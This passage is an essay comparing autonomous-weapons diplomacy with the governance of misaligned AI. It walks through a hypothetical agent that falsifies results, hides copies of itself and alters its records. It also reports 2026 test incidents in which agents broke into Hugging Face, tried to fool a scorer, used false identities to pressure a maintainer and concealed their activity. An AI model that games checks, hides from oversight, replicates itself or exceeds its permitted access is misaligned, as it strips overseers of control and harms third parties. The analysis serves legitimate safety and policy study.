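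Before the November 2026 review conference, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the word "develop" because, the conference's president said, some delegations objected even to "negotiate". The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate and no commitment to a binding treaty. The expert group may recommend one, but any single country can block it.

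UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to extend talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Max Tegmark, who founded FLI, the organisation for which Aguirre had written, was much harsher, saying that states had agreed it was enough to talk "for the 14th year" while the weapons were enabling atrocities.

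### Slow progress or a warning

Someone who still sees the weapons talks as a dry run for AI rules could point to how the group's task has progressed. In 2021 it was to consider possible measures, in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to develop the instrument. Each task depended on the one before it. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules throughout, but they joined the consensus on a text that requires human control and judgement. Rival governments have therefore agreed on some terms for what people must do when a machine selects targets, and no such terms existed when the talks began.

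Arms control is often this slow. The ban on anti-personnel landmines came 17 years after the first restrictions on landmines. By that standard, thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons, which were still mostly experimental when the talks began, are not an obvious failure, and Nakamitsu insists that a binding treaty is still possible. If she is right, governments may come to talks on AGI with people who have already argued about what a machine is "capable of" and what counts as control.

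The pessimistic reading starts from Aguirre's own premise that weapons are the easiest case. If they are, and states have still not agreed even to start negotiating binding limits on them, the prospects for AGI look poor. The question of legal form that divided the group in 2018 is still open. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had proposed negotiations, complained to the Associated Press that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. This would matter more for AGI if it developed within the next decade.

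The agreement's contents are also discouraging for anyone who wants to reuse them. Human Rights Watch found that the final version of the 2026 report no longer mentioned design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These are among the terms a rule on AI would most need, because developers have to predict and explain a system's behaviour before they release it. The 2019 report had mentioned risks during design and development, so the later text is a step back on this point, although the earlier principles still exist.

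The talks have also protected civilian AI from the start. Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 report includes the view that the group's work should not hamper civilian research on intelligent autonomous systems. In 2019 the group added that states should not restrict research on autonomous technology solely because someone could use it in weapons. A government could cite these statements as a precedent against limiting civilian AI for other reasons, such as the risk of losing control of it, although the statements do not forbid such limits.

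If Aguirre's critics were right that weapons are a hard case, because armed forces want them and arms companies profit from them, then the stalemate is weaker evidence that rules for AI in general will fail. An agreement on testing civilian AI systems, for example, might be easier because it would not require an army to give up an advantage in war. But this argument abandons the claim that made weapons attractive as a first step. It also assumes that governments will not come to see advanced AI as a source of military power, which seems doubtful.

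The CCW's consensus rule may also be partly responsible for the stalemate, since a majority of its members supported negotiations in 2026 but could not start them. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that states could instead adopt a treaty through an independent process, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That might well produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, initially without the major military powers. It could still change their behaviour by making the weapons harder to defend in public.

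A treaty among willing countries would be much less useful for AGI than for mines. Many countries can make or buy mines, so such a treaty removes many of them even if some powers refuse to join. But only a few countries are home to companies that can build the most advanced AI systems. An AGI treaty without the United States and China would leave most of the leading developers free to continue, and a weapons treaty without them would not have given either country any practice in accepting limits.

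## How a misaligned AI system could gain power before any force is used

Any limit on what AI systems may do has to take effect while people can still enforce it. Researchers who worry about misalignment describe step by step how a system could gain enough power that people could no longer enforce one. Their account begins with a training run, and most of the human decisions in it look like ordinary business decisions.

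### From a training run to loss of control

Suppose a company trains an agent to run research experiments, and its engineers reward the agent whenever an experiment scores better on a set of measurements. They want real improvements, but the training produces an agent that pursues high scores by whatever means work. During testing, the easiest way to get a high score is to make a real improvement, so the engineers notice nothing wrong. Nobody has attacked anyone at this point, but the agent has a goal that the engineers did not choose, even though they decided what to reward, what to test and when to stop training.

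The company then puts the agent to work. A manager lets it run code, read internal documents, spend a fixed sum on cloud computing and start other agents to help it. Each permission is sensible in itself, because an agent that has to ask before every experiment saves little time. The manager grants them to raise productivity, and there is still no attack, but they determine what the agent could do later.

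More computing power would let the agent run more experiments. Access to the system that stores the measurements would help even more, since the agent could then change them. If the staff switched off one copy of the agent, other copies could carry on, and influence over the staff might stop them from trying to switch any off. If the agent is capable enough to plan that far ahead, its goal and circumstances would lead it to seek all of these, without any person deciding that it should and without an attack on anyone.

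The agent can gain some of these things openly. For example, it can report excellent results and request a larger budget, which the manager approves without knowing that the results are false. It can gain others secretly, perhaps by using a password from an internal document to run copies of itself on another company's servers. The relevant human decision may then have been made months earlier, when somebody left the password in the document. The agent has broken into the other company's computers, but without violence, and the company's staff may not notice.

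Once an agent has made hidden copies of itself, it becomes harder to correct. The company's staff can switch off the agent they know about but not the hidden copies. If the agent can alter its own records, an investigation may find nothing. By then the company may also depend on the agent for most of its research. A manager who wants to stop it would have to justify closing down much of the business on incomplete evidence, and may well put the decision off. The company could lose control at this stage without any use of force. The agent might use force later, or get people to use it, but it would already have the power that made it dangerous.

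*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews definitions of loss of control. It can be active, when a system undermines human control, or passive, when people stop exercising oversight. The company's case involves both, since the agent hides its copies and the manager delays. Loss of control can also happen suddenly, in an open takeover, or build up over years as people grow more dependent on AI. The paper quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists power-seeking as one possible source of loss of control, alongside others such as deception and self-replication.

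Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a system could take control away from people just by disrupting their country's food supply, because they could no longer reliably get food. Loss of control in this sense doesn't require anything close to superintelligence and has long been possible. This is a useful warning against looking only for machines that accumulate power. But the definition is so broad that it is little help in understanding what worries people most about misaligned AI, which is that the system might work against attempts to correct it.

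The company's story could end harmlessly if training produced the intended goal, the manager granted fewer permissions, or the staff noticed the false results. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued mostly about the middle of the story, where an agent with an odd but unambitious goal finds more power useful.

### Why very different goals might favour the same means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, since it can't win games while it is off, and would try to acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more generally that intelligent agents with different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for a wide range of goals. They include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving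 oneself and acquiring resources. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, "instrumental" because the agent values these things only for what they help it achieve.

Sceptics reply that the thesis projects human instincts onto machines. They argue that people want status and fear death because they evolved to, whereas programs did not evolve that way. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

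They modelled the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states together with the chances that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number and stands for a goal. An optimal policy is a plan that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues then defined the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

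POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the present state s, V* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions considered. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction in front turns the total into roughly an average per step.

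If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent that can immediately move to the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random numbers is on average 2/3. Having more options gives an agent more power, and the calculation assumes nothing about instincts.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. If the four rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, being switched off gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles. In the rest, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by staying on. The main result, proved by Turner and colleagues, generalises this. Roughly, if the places an agent can end up after one choice include a copy of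 those it can reach after another, the first choice is better in at least as many shuffles as the second, whatever reward function one starts with. Since being switched off leads nowhere else, optimal agents in many such worlds tend to avoid it.

A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the guaranteed share from a half to three quarters in a small example with four such resting places. It suggested that in the video game Pac-Man, where the player has far more options, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

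The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must follow an optimal policy in a finite, fully observable world with the right symmetries. The result about being switched off also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over the very long run. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expected their conclusions to hold more widely but did not prove it.

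The theorem also uses "power" in a milder sense than the everyday one. A household robot that avoids smashing a vase preserves its options, so it counts as keeping more power than one that smashes it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else.

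In the theorem, "most" means most shuffles of the rewards, but developers do not choose a reward function by shuffling. They try to choose a good one, and could for instance reward an agent for allowing people to switch it off. Turner and colleagues concede that developers usually try, but think that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to specify. The argument therefore still depends largely on how well training works, which the theorem does not address.

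### Objections to the theory

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by asking what a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds that it would lean towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or give it more options later. But he concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

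Two of the biases can also conflict. If the research agent broke into another company's servers, it would have more options afterwards but be much less sure of what would happen next. Discussing a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow described a conflict of this kind and said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given case. A rational agent with random desires might therefore leave the servers alone.

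Gallow expected critics to object to how he spreads probabilities over desires, and the objection is reasonable. He assumes that how much an agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values others, which is unlikely to be true of a goal that comes out of training. An agent that pursues high scores will value nearly every future in which it gets a high score, and extra computing power may help in many of them. The theorem has the same problem, because shuffling rewards also ignores how similar the states are. Both sides reason about goals chosen at random, which is not how developers train agents.

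The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading power-seeking theorems do not establish what people cite them for, which is that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that disempowers humanity. His criticism seems fair if Turner and colleagues' theorem is used as a forecast, since by their own account it leaves out imperfect agents and the effect on other people. It applies less if the theorem is used only to show that an agent can have reasons to avoid being switched off without fearing death.

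Other critics dispute particular items on Bostrom's list or the logic that connects them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Gallow, by contrast, does find a bias towards keeping one's desires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Nathaniel Sharadin, points out that the argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and finds that two prominent accounts of promotion do not support its conclusion about danger.

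The theory thus counters the objection that power-seeking is only a human instinct projected onto machines. It cannot give the probability that a particular agent will seek power, which depends on what the agent learned in training and on how easy power is to get. In the summer of 2026, three organisations published evidence about agents that had tried to get access they were not supposed to have.

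### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation.

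METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote out as it worked. Because there were so many records, they relied on other AI agents to analyse most of them. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators caught late.

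Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers gained working credentials, the ability to run code on the platform's servers, and private database records and code. Agents on the board also gained wider internet access and eventually administrator credentials for part of OpenAI's infrastructure. All this happened during testing. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

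METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and agents with impossible tasks searched for another way to pass. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper on the test and concluded that a scorer would check their records for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

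The investigators had an AI system sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the sorting carefully. In a summary of the findings, the Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the effort to cheat. On this reading, the agents were pursuing a narrow task in a badly designed test. They sought power, in the sense of access well beyond what the task allowed, but had little use for it apart from the test.

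The more worrying interpretation rests on behaviour that the aim of passing the test does not explain. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs or risked failing their tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Many wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, but they usually continued anyway. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to contact an outside researcher. But none alerted a person at OpenAI or Hugging Face, and a search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

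*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot". If training made the agents willing to help one another get around human limits, they could do the same in other work. Another possible explanation is that they treated messages from other agents as instructions, since an OpenAI researcher told the team that they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which is the information most needed to choose between these explanations.

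### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safety filters.

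In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. But AISI says that most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused.

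The agents gained very little from this. AISI found no real-world harm, and the agents made no attempt to break out of the test environment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions a set of accounts and materials that outlasted a run and that later agents could reuse, and according to AISI, some did. This is a small example of one agent's gains passing to another, though all the agents were working on the same challenge.

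AISI mostly attributes the agent's conduct to the task. The agent was trying to solve a hard challenge, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it seem that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people, because testers had not previously thought it necessary. AISI could not establish when, or whether, the agent treated its targets as real. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted.

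But AISI says the faulty instructions do not fully explain the agent's behavior, because in some runs it behaved the same way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. When someone publicly questioned its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. That may be right, but an agent can pursue its task and still be misaligned, like the one that edits a test to raise its score. The remaining dispute is whether the agent in AISI's test had any aim that would outlast the task.

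### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest in April, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

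In four runs, a model called Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, collected a security company's credentials from one of them and used these to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, later recognised that the target was real and stopped. As at OpenAI and AISI, the models gained this access during testing.

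Mythos 5's run contains a small real example of a simple task creating a use for money. To publish the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. When the model could not find a free number, it tried to raise money for one. It failed, then found an email provider that did not require a number and stopped trying to raise money. This resembles the pattern Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but the model sought money only while it needed it for the next step. That fits the narrow reading better than the idea of an agent that accumulates resources for any goals it may have later.

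Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". The models had been told to break into something and misinformed about what was real. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and was still arranging an independent review when it published its account.

The false information explains less of Opus 4.7's behaviour. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but carried on anyway. Anthropic says it continued because it thought the real system was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation and never returned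 to the question. Someone who reads these cases as signs of misalignment could argue that the models found reasons to continue despite evidence that they should stop. The newest model did stop, which is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

### How far the agents got

In all three cases, people's decisions gave the agents the opportunity to attack, but no one decided to attack the victims. Testers gave the agents difficult or impossible tasks, switched off filters, and left or opened routes to the internet. These decisions correspond to the manager's decision about permissions in the company's story, except that the testers expected the agents to try to break into something.

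The agents gained access they were not supposed to have, but there is no sign that they accumulated lasting power. Anthropic found no model that had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. At OpenAI, most of the important agents in the attack stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Agents did pass on information, and one that was running low on budget sent its notes to another that had the same task and much more of its budget left. But they did this to get through a test, and there is no record of agents later using their gains for a different purpose.

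People could also still correct the agents, though not always at the first attempt. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert. At OpenAI, heavy use by agents caused an outage on 4 July, and an investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system and were leaving messages for one another there. OpenAI replaced that system with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages, and approved new experiments the next day. By the evening of 8 July, however, agents in the new experiments had built the message board from which they would organise the attack. The compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July, beyond the period METR examined.

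We cannot infer from these cases how often this would happen in ordinary use, because they all come from cybersecurity tests, where breaking into things is the assignment, and the models ran without the usual safeguards. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, which makes their behaviour in it harder to interpret. A better way to choose between the two readings would be to give the same models long assignments unrelated to hacking, with no scorer to defeat, and see whether they still collect credentials they do not need. If they did, narrow task pursuit would no longer be a good explanation.

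## Which of those steps the weapons rules reach

A company could lose control of its research agent without anyone firing a shot, and the objection to the weapons precedent rests on that possibility. Written out as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The weapons rules impose duties only when somebody uses force against a target.
2. A misaligned AI system can gain decisive power without anybody using force.
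3. So every government could obey every weapons rule, and people could still lose control of an AI system.

"Decisive" power here means enough to bring about that loss of control.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is false as it stands. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to review the legality of every new weapon, even one that nobody ever fires. The premise has to be the weaker claim that the weapons rules impose duties only in connection with a weapon, or with force that somebody uses or plans to use.

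The GGE elements, the Pentagon directive, the US-China statement and even the broader treaty that Human Rights Watch proposed in 2020 all concern a weapon or a use of force, so they don't cover an agent that runs experiments for a research company.

Many international lawyers accept that a cyber operation can be an attack under IHL if people can reasonably expect it to injure someone or damage objects. If an army used an agent to wreck a city's water pumps during a war, the rules on attacks could apply even though the agent had no weapon in the ordinary sense. But those rules would not cover most of what a power-seeking agent might do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took credentials and data, which most of those lawyers would probably not call an attack even in wartime.

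The second premise claims only that something can happen. In the incidents of 2026, agents got into other organisations' systems without violence, which supports part of the premise, but they came nowhere near decisive power. One could object that decisive power requires force in the end. A government can send the police to cut the electricity to a data centre, and if the system inside can't prevent that, people arguably still control it. However, an agent with copies in several countries might survive the loss of one data centre, and a company that depended heavily on its agent might never ask for the electricity to be cut. Neither case involves force, so the premise is plausible, though how likely such an outcome is remains open.

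The argument shows only that a country could comply with every rule on human control of weapons and still be harmed by misaligned AI. That doesn't make the weapons rules useless, and they might offer lessons for writing rules on misaligned AI. The two risks could also overlap, since an army might train the misaligned system.

### From training to the use of force

The table follows the research company's agent from training to a possible use of force and lists the closest weapons rule for each step. "Draft" means the GGE text of December 2025, which was provisional and non-binding.

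| Step | Does a weapons rule apply? | Whom does it bind? | What does it demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gives the agent a goal nobody intended | Only if a state is developing or buying the system as a weapon or part of one | States that have joined the 1977 treaty | A legal review of the weapon (binding) |
| Tests fail to reveal the goal | Only for a weapon | States | Tests and realistic simulations (draft) |
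| The company deploys the agent and grants it permissions | Only if the agent directs a weapon | States, commanders and operators | Legal judgements about the attack (binding); limits on targets, time and area (draft) |
| The agent gains access, money or computing power beyond its task | Not for a civilian agent; for a weapon, only if it changes its own mission | States | No significant change to the mission without human intervention (draft) |
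| The agent hides copies of itself on another company's servers | No | Nobody | Nothing, though laws on computer crime may apply |
| Staff can no longer reliably correct or stop the agent | Only for a weapon | States | A way to deactivate the weapon, or a mechanism by which it disables itself (draft) |
| The agent attacks people, or gets others to do so | Yes, in an armed conflict | States, armed groups and individuals, but not the agent | Distinction, proportionality and precautions (binding) |

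The rules fit imperfectly even in the last row. If the agent persuaded soldiers to attack a village, the soldiers would be responsible. But if it took over an armed drone and fired its weapons without any human decision, there would be no person to treat as the attacker under IHL, because the rules are written for attacks that a person decides to make. The drone's owner might still have to answer for poor security, and the state would have reason to investigate.

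### Legal review and the life cycle of a weapon

A defender of the precedent would point out that some rules do apply in the early rows, because if the system is a weapon, states have duties long before they use it. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the United Kingdom warned at the GGE's final session that states would miss an important kind of governance if they focused too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in a weapon's life cycle, which runs from design to retirement.

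In its December draft, the GGE on LAWS wanted states to ensure human judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of a weapon, and to take the prohibitions and measures into account in its design and development as well as its use. A similar rule for the research company would cover the decisions that matter most if the agent turns out to be misaligned: what its engineers reward, how they test the agent and which permissions the manager grants.

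The Pentagon directive also applies early. Its January 2023 version requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before forces receive them.

The adopted GGE report kept less of the life-cycle approach than the draft contained. Human Rights Watch reported that the references to design and development were removed. When In den Bosch presented the report, he described measures to reduce risk "at various stages of the life cycle", according to the United Nations transcript. These accounts can both be true, because a state can review, test and learn to operate a weapon at different stages without the report placing any duty on the people who design it.

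Article 36 is the strongest of the early duties because it already binds the states that have joined the treaty. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon would need to establish what targets it can recognise and in which conditions it makes mistakes, and then compare this with the law. If the weapon could not tell ambulances from troop carriers in fog, for example, they might approve it only for clear weather.

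The December draft listed legal reviews among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots asked the group in March 2026 to delete the last phrase, pointing out that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal obligation. By the last evening of the talks, the provision on reviews seems to have used the word "must". Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye including it in a list of paragraphs with that wording. On Türkiye's reading, the stronger verb changes little for states outside the 1977 treaty, such as Türkiye or the United States. Those states can still review weapons under their own policies.

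The draft also called for a new review whenever a modification significantly changed a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. This rule would be demanding for AI because developers often retrain models after release. A navy that installed an updated model in a weapon might have to repeat much of the earlier work.

But a legal review is not designed to discover a hidden goal. At the final session, Singapore cited ICRC commentaries for the view that states assess a weapon's effects based on its normal, intended or expected use. A misaligned system may perform exactly as intended while engineers test it, as the research agent did. Reviewers could do everything the standard requires and still approve such a weapon. They could ask for evidence about how it behaves when it can get around its limits, but they would first have to suspect that it might try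 to.

### Testing, predictability and effects

The reviewers get much of their evidence from tests. The December draft called for states to test and evaluate LAWS, including in realistic simulations of their operational environments. According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the text also required a weapon's targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC urged states to keep these requirements because they make human control meaningful. The same paragraph covered traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct what a system did, and explainability, which lets people understand why it did so.

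The research company would need its agent to have the same properties. It can't decide sensibly which permissions to give an agent whose behaviour it can't predict, and if it can't trace the agent's actions, it may never find the hidden copies.

The terms stayed in the draft until the final days. On 3 September, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability. The same day, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard certain terms, apparently these, as agreed in IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He tried to keep them by adding clarifications, but Human Rights Watch reported that the final text no longer mentioned any of the four.

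According to In den Bosch, the adopted report still requires that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances "can be understood". This is weaker than an earlier version, which asked states to ensure that people did understand them. He thought that was difficult to guarantee. A thorough manual might make a weapon's effects understandable even if the commander never read it.

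There is a stronger case that states are bound by the draft's ban on using LAWS whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", because the ban restates what IHL already requires. This rule about use also affects design, since a state that wants to use a weapon lawfully has to build or buy one whose effects its commanders can foresee. Human Rights Watch says the final report still includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

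The clause applies only "in an attack", so it can miss what a misaligned AI does at other times. An autonomous weapon might hit only lawful targets but copy itself to other military computers between missions. Commanders could comply with the clause by anticipating and limiting every effect of the weapon's attacks, without doing anything about the copies.

### A system that changes its own mission

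The clause closest to power-seeking is the December draft's ban on weapons significantly modifying their own mission parameters without human intervention. Those parameters might include the area a weapon may search and the types of target it may attack. The ban included changes through "real-time machine learning", so it also covered a weapon that learned a new pattern of behaviour during the mission without editing a setting.

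An agent that raises its own spending limit does much the same thing as a weapon that enlarges its own search area. In both cases, a person set a limit because they did not know exactly what the system would do, and the limit is useless if the system can remove it. The clause could also apply before the system has harmed anyone, which is unusual among the weapons rules.

The clause's strictness would depend on the word "significantly". In den Bosch considered "substantially" ambiguous and replaced it with "material" in what appears to be the same clause in the revised draft of 3 September. Neither word specifies who decides whether a change is large enough to need a person's approval. If the programmers leave that judgement to the weapon, a misaligned system could classify each of its changes as minor. Human Rights Watch (2026) described the safeguard more strictly, as an assurance that "only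 a human" could change the target and mission parameters, and asked states to retain it.

It is unclear how much of the clause the adopted report contains. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood the relevant paragraph to allow a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised, including to protect itself and navigate, so some version of the clause was evidently still in the text. Since France later counted such limits among the omissions, states either deleted the clause in the last few hours or left something weaker than France wanted.

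Even the full clause would not cover some of the behaviour that worries AI researchers. A weapon could keep to its search area, time limit and target list while collecting passwords from the military network. Whether that counted as changing the mission would depend on whether anyone had included network access in the mission parameters.

### The deleted paragraph on manufacture

One paragraph of the December draft covered making weapons, and said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL. A state could keep, acquire or transfer the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them when it no longer needed them. This was the closest the text came to saying that states should not build certain autonomous systems at all.

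In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the adoption. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the revised draft under that date. In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He acknowledged that the paragraph might become part of future negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Austria noted that the paragraph dealt with "manufacturing and other issues", and Brazil expected future work to resolve the matter.

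The stated reason concerns the form of the text. France reminded the group that day that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and a group with such a mandate could write "shall" without the same difficulty. Anews reports that after the November review conference the ICRC again called for a binding instrument restricting both the development and the use of autonomous weapons. The paragraph could therefore return in some form during the next two years. Nothing suggests that states restored it before adopting the report.

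Türkiye put on record its understanding that nothing in the final report should affect the ability of states to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities", or require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data sets. No other delegation spoke when In den Bosch invited further comments. Türkiye's understanding does not bind other governments, but one that wanted to keep AI research out of any future rules could quote it. An inspector looking for the origin of an unintended goal would also want to see source code and training data.

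For misaligned AI, however, the deletion matters less than it seems, because the paragraph would have covered only LAWS that nobody could use lawfully. A company could have trained and released a civilian AI agent, however dangerous, without affecting any state's compliance.

### Where a weapon begins and ends

Every early duty has the same limit, because it covers only weapons. States review weapons, test them and restrict changes to their missions. The reply corrects the objection's claim about when the rules begin to apply, but not its claim about what they apply to.

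But it has become harder to decide what belongs to a weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines the wording that states adopted. That wording describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which Sari takes to mean they had to be necessary for the weapon to operate. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fail that test, because the battery can fire without it.

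The new wording may include much looser combinations. Sari describes a network in which one sensor detects a possible target, a program analyses the data and a weapon then attacks. The sensors and programs might differ each time, so it might not be possible to say in advance which of them made up the autonomous weapon. Read literally, the capability test might even include a component just because it could help find a target. Sari suggests that Article 36 might then require states to review assets that are not weapons themselves, though he doubts whether states intended this. In den Bosch had told the group that the new wording meant the same as the old.

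If the broad reading is correct, a general-purpose AI model could come under weapons review because an army had connected it to such a network. This is the best argument that weapons rules already cover some of the AI systems that companies sell to the general public, but it is a narrow one. Reviewers would ask whether attacks that relied on the model would be lawful, and would have no duty to examine how it behaves in civilian uses such as banking.

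### One model on an armed boat and in a data centre

Suppose a company trains an AI model and sells it to two customers. A navy installs it on an uncrewed armed boat, where it steers, searches for enemy missile boats and fires at those it finds. A cloud-computing firm uses it to manage servers and lets it rent more within a monthly budget. During training, the company rewarded the model for finishing tasks and rarely penalised it for exceeding limits, so the model learned to exceed limits that got in the way of a task.

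During a war, the navy orders the boat to search one square of sea for six hours. The model finds no missile boats there, so it alters the boundary in its mission file, takes the boat towards a busy shipping lane and attacks a ferry. At the cloud firm, the other copy runs out of money before finishing its work. It uses another department's account to rent several hundred servers and labels them as maintenance equipment so nobody will question the cost.

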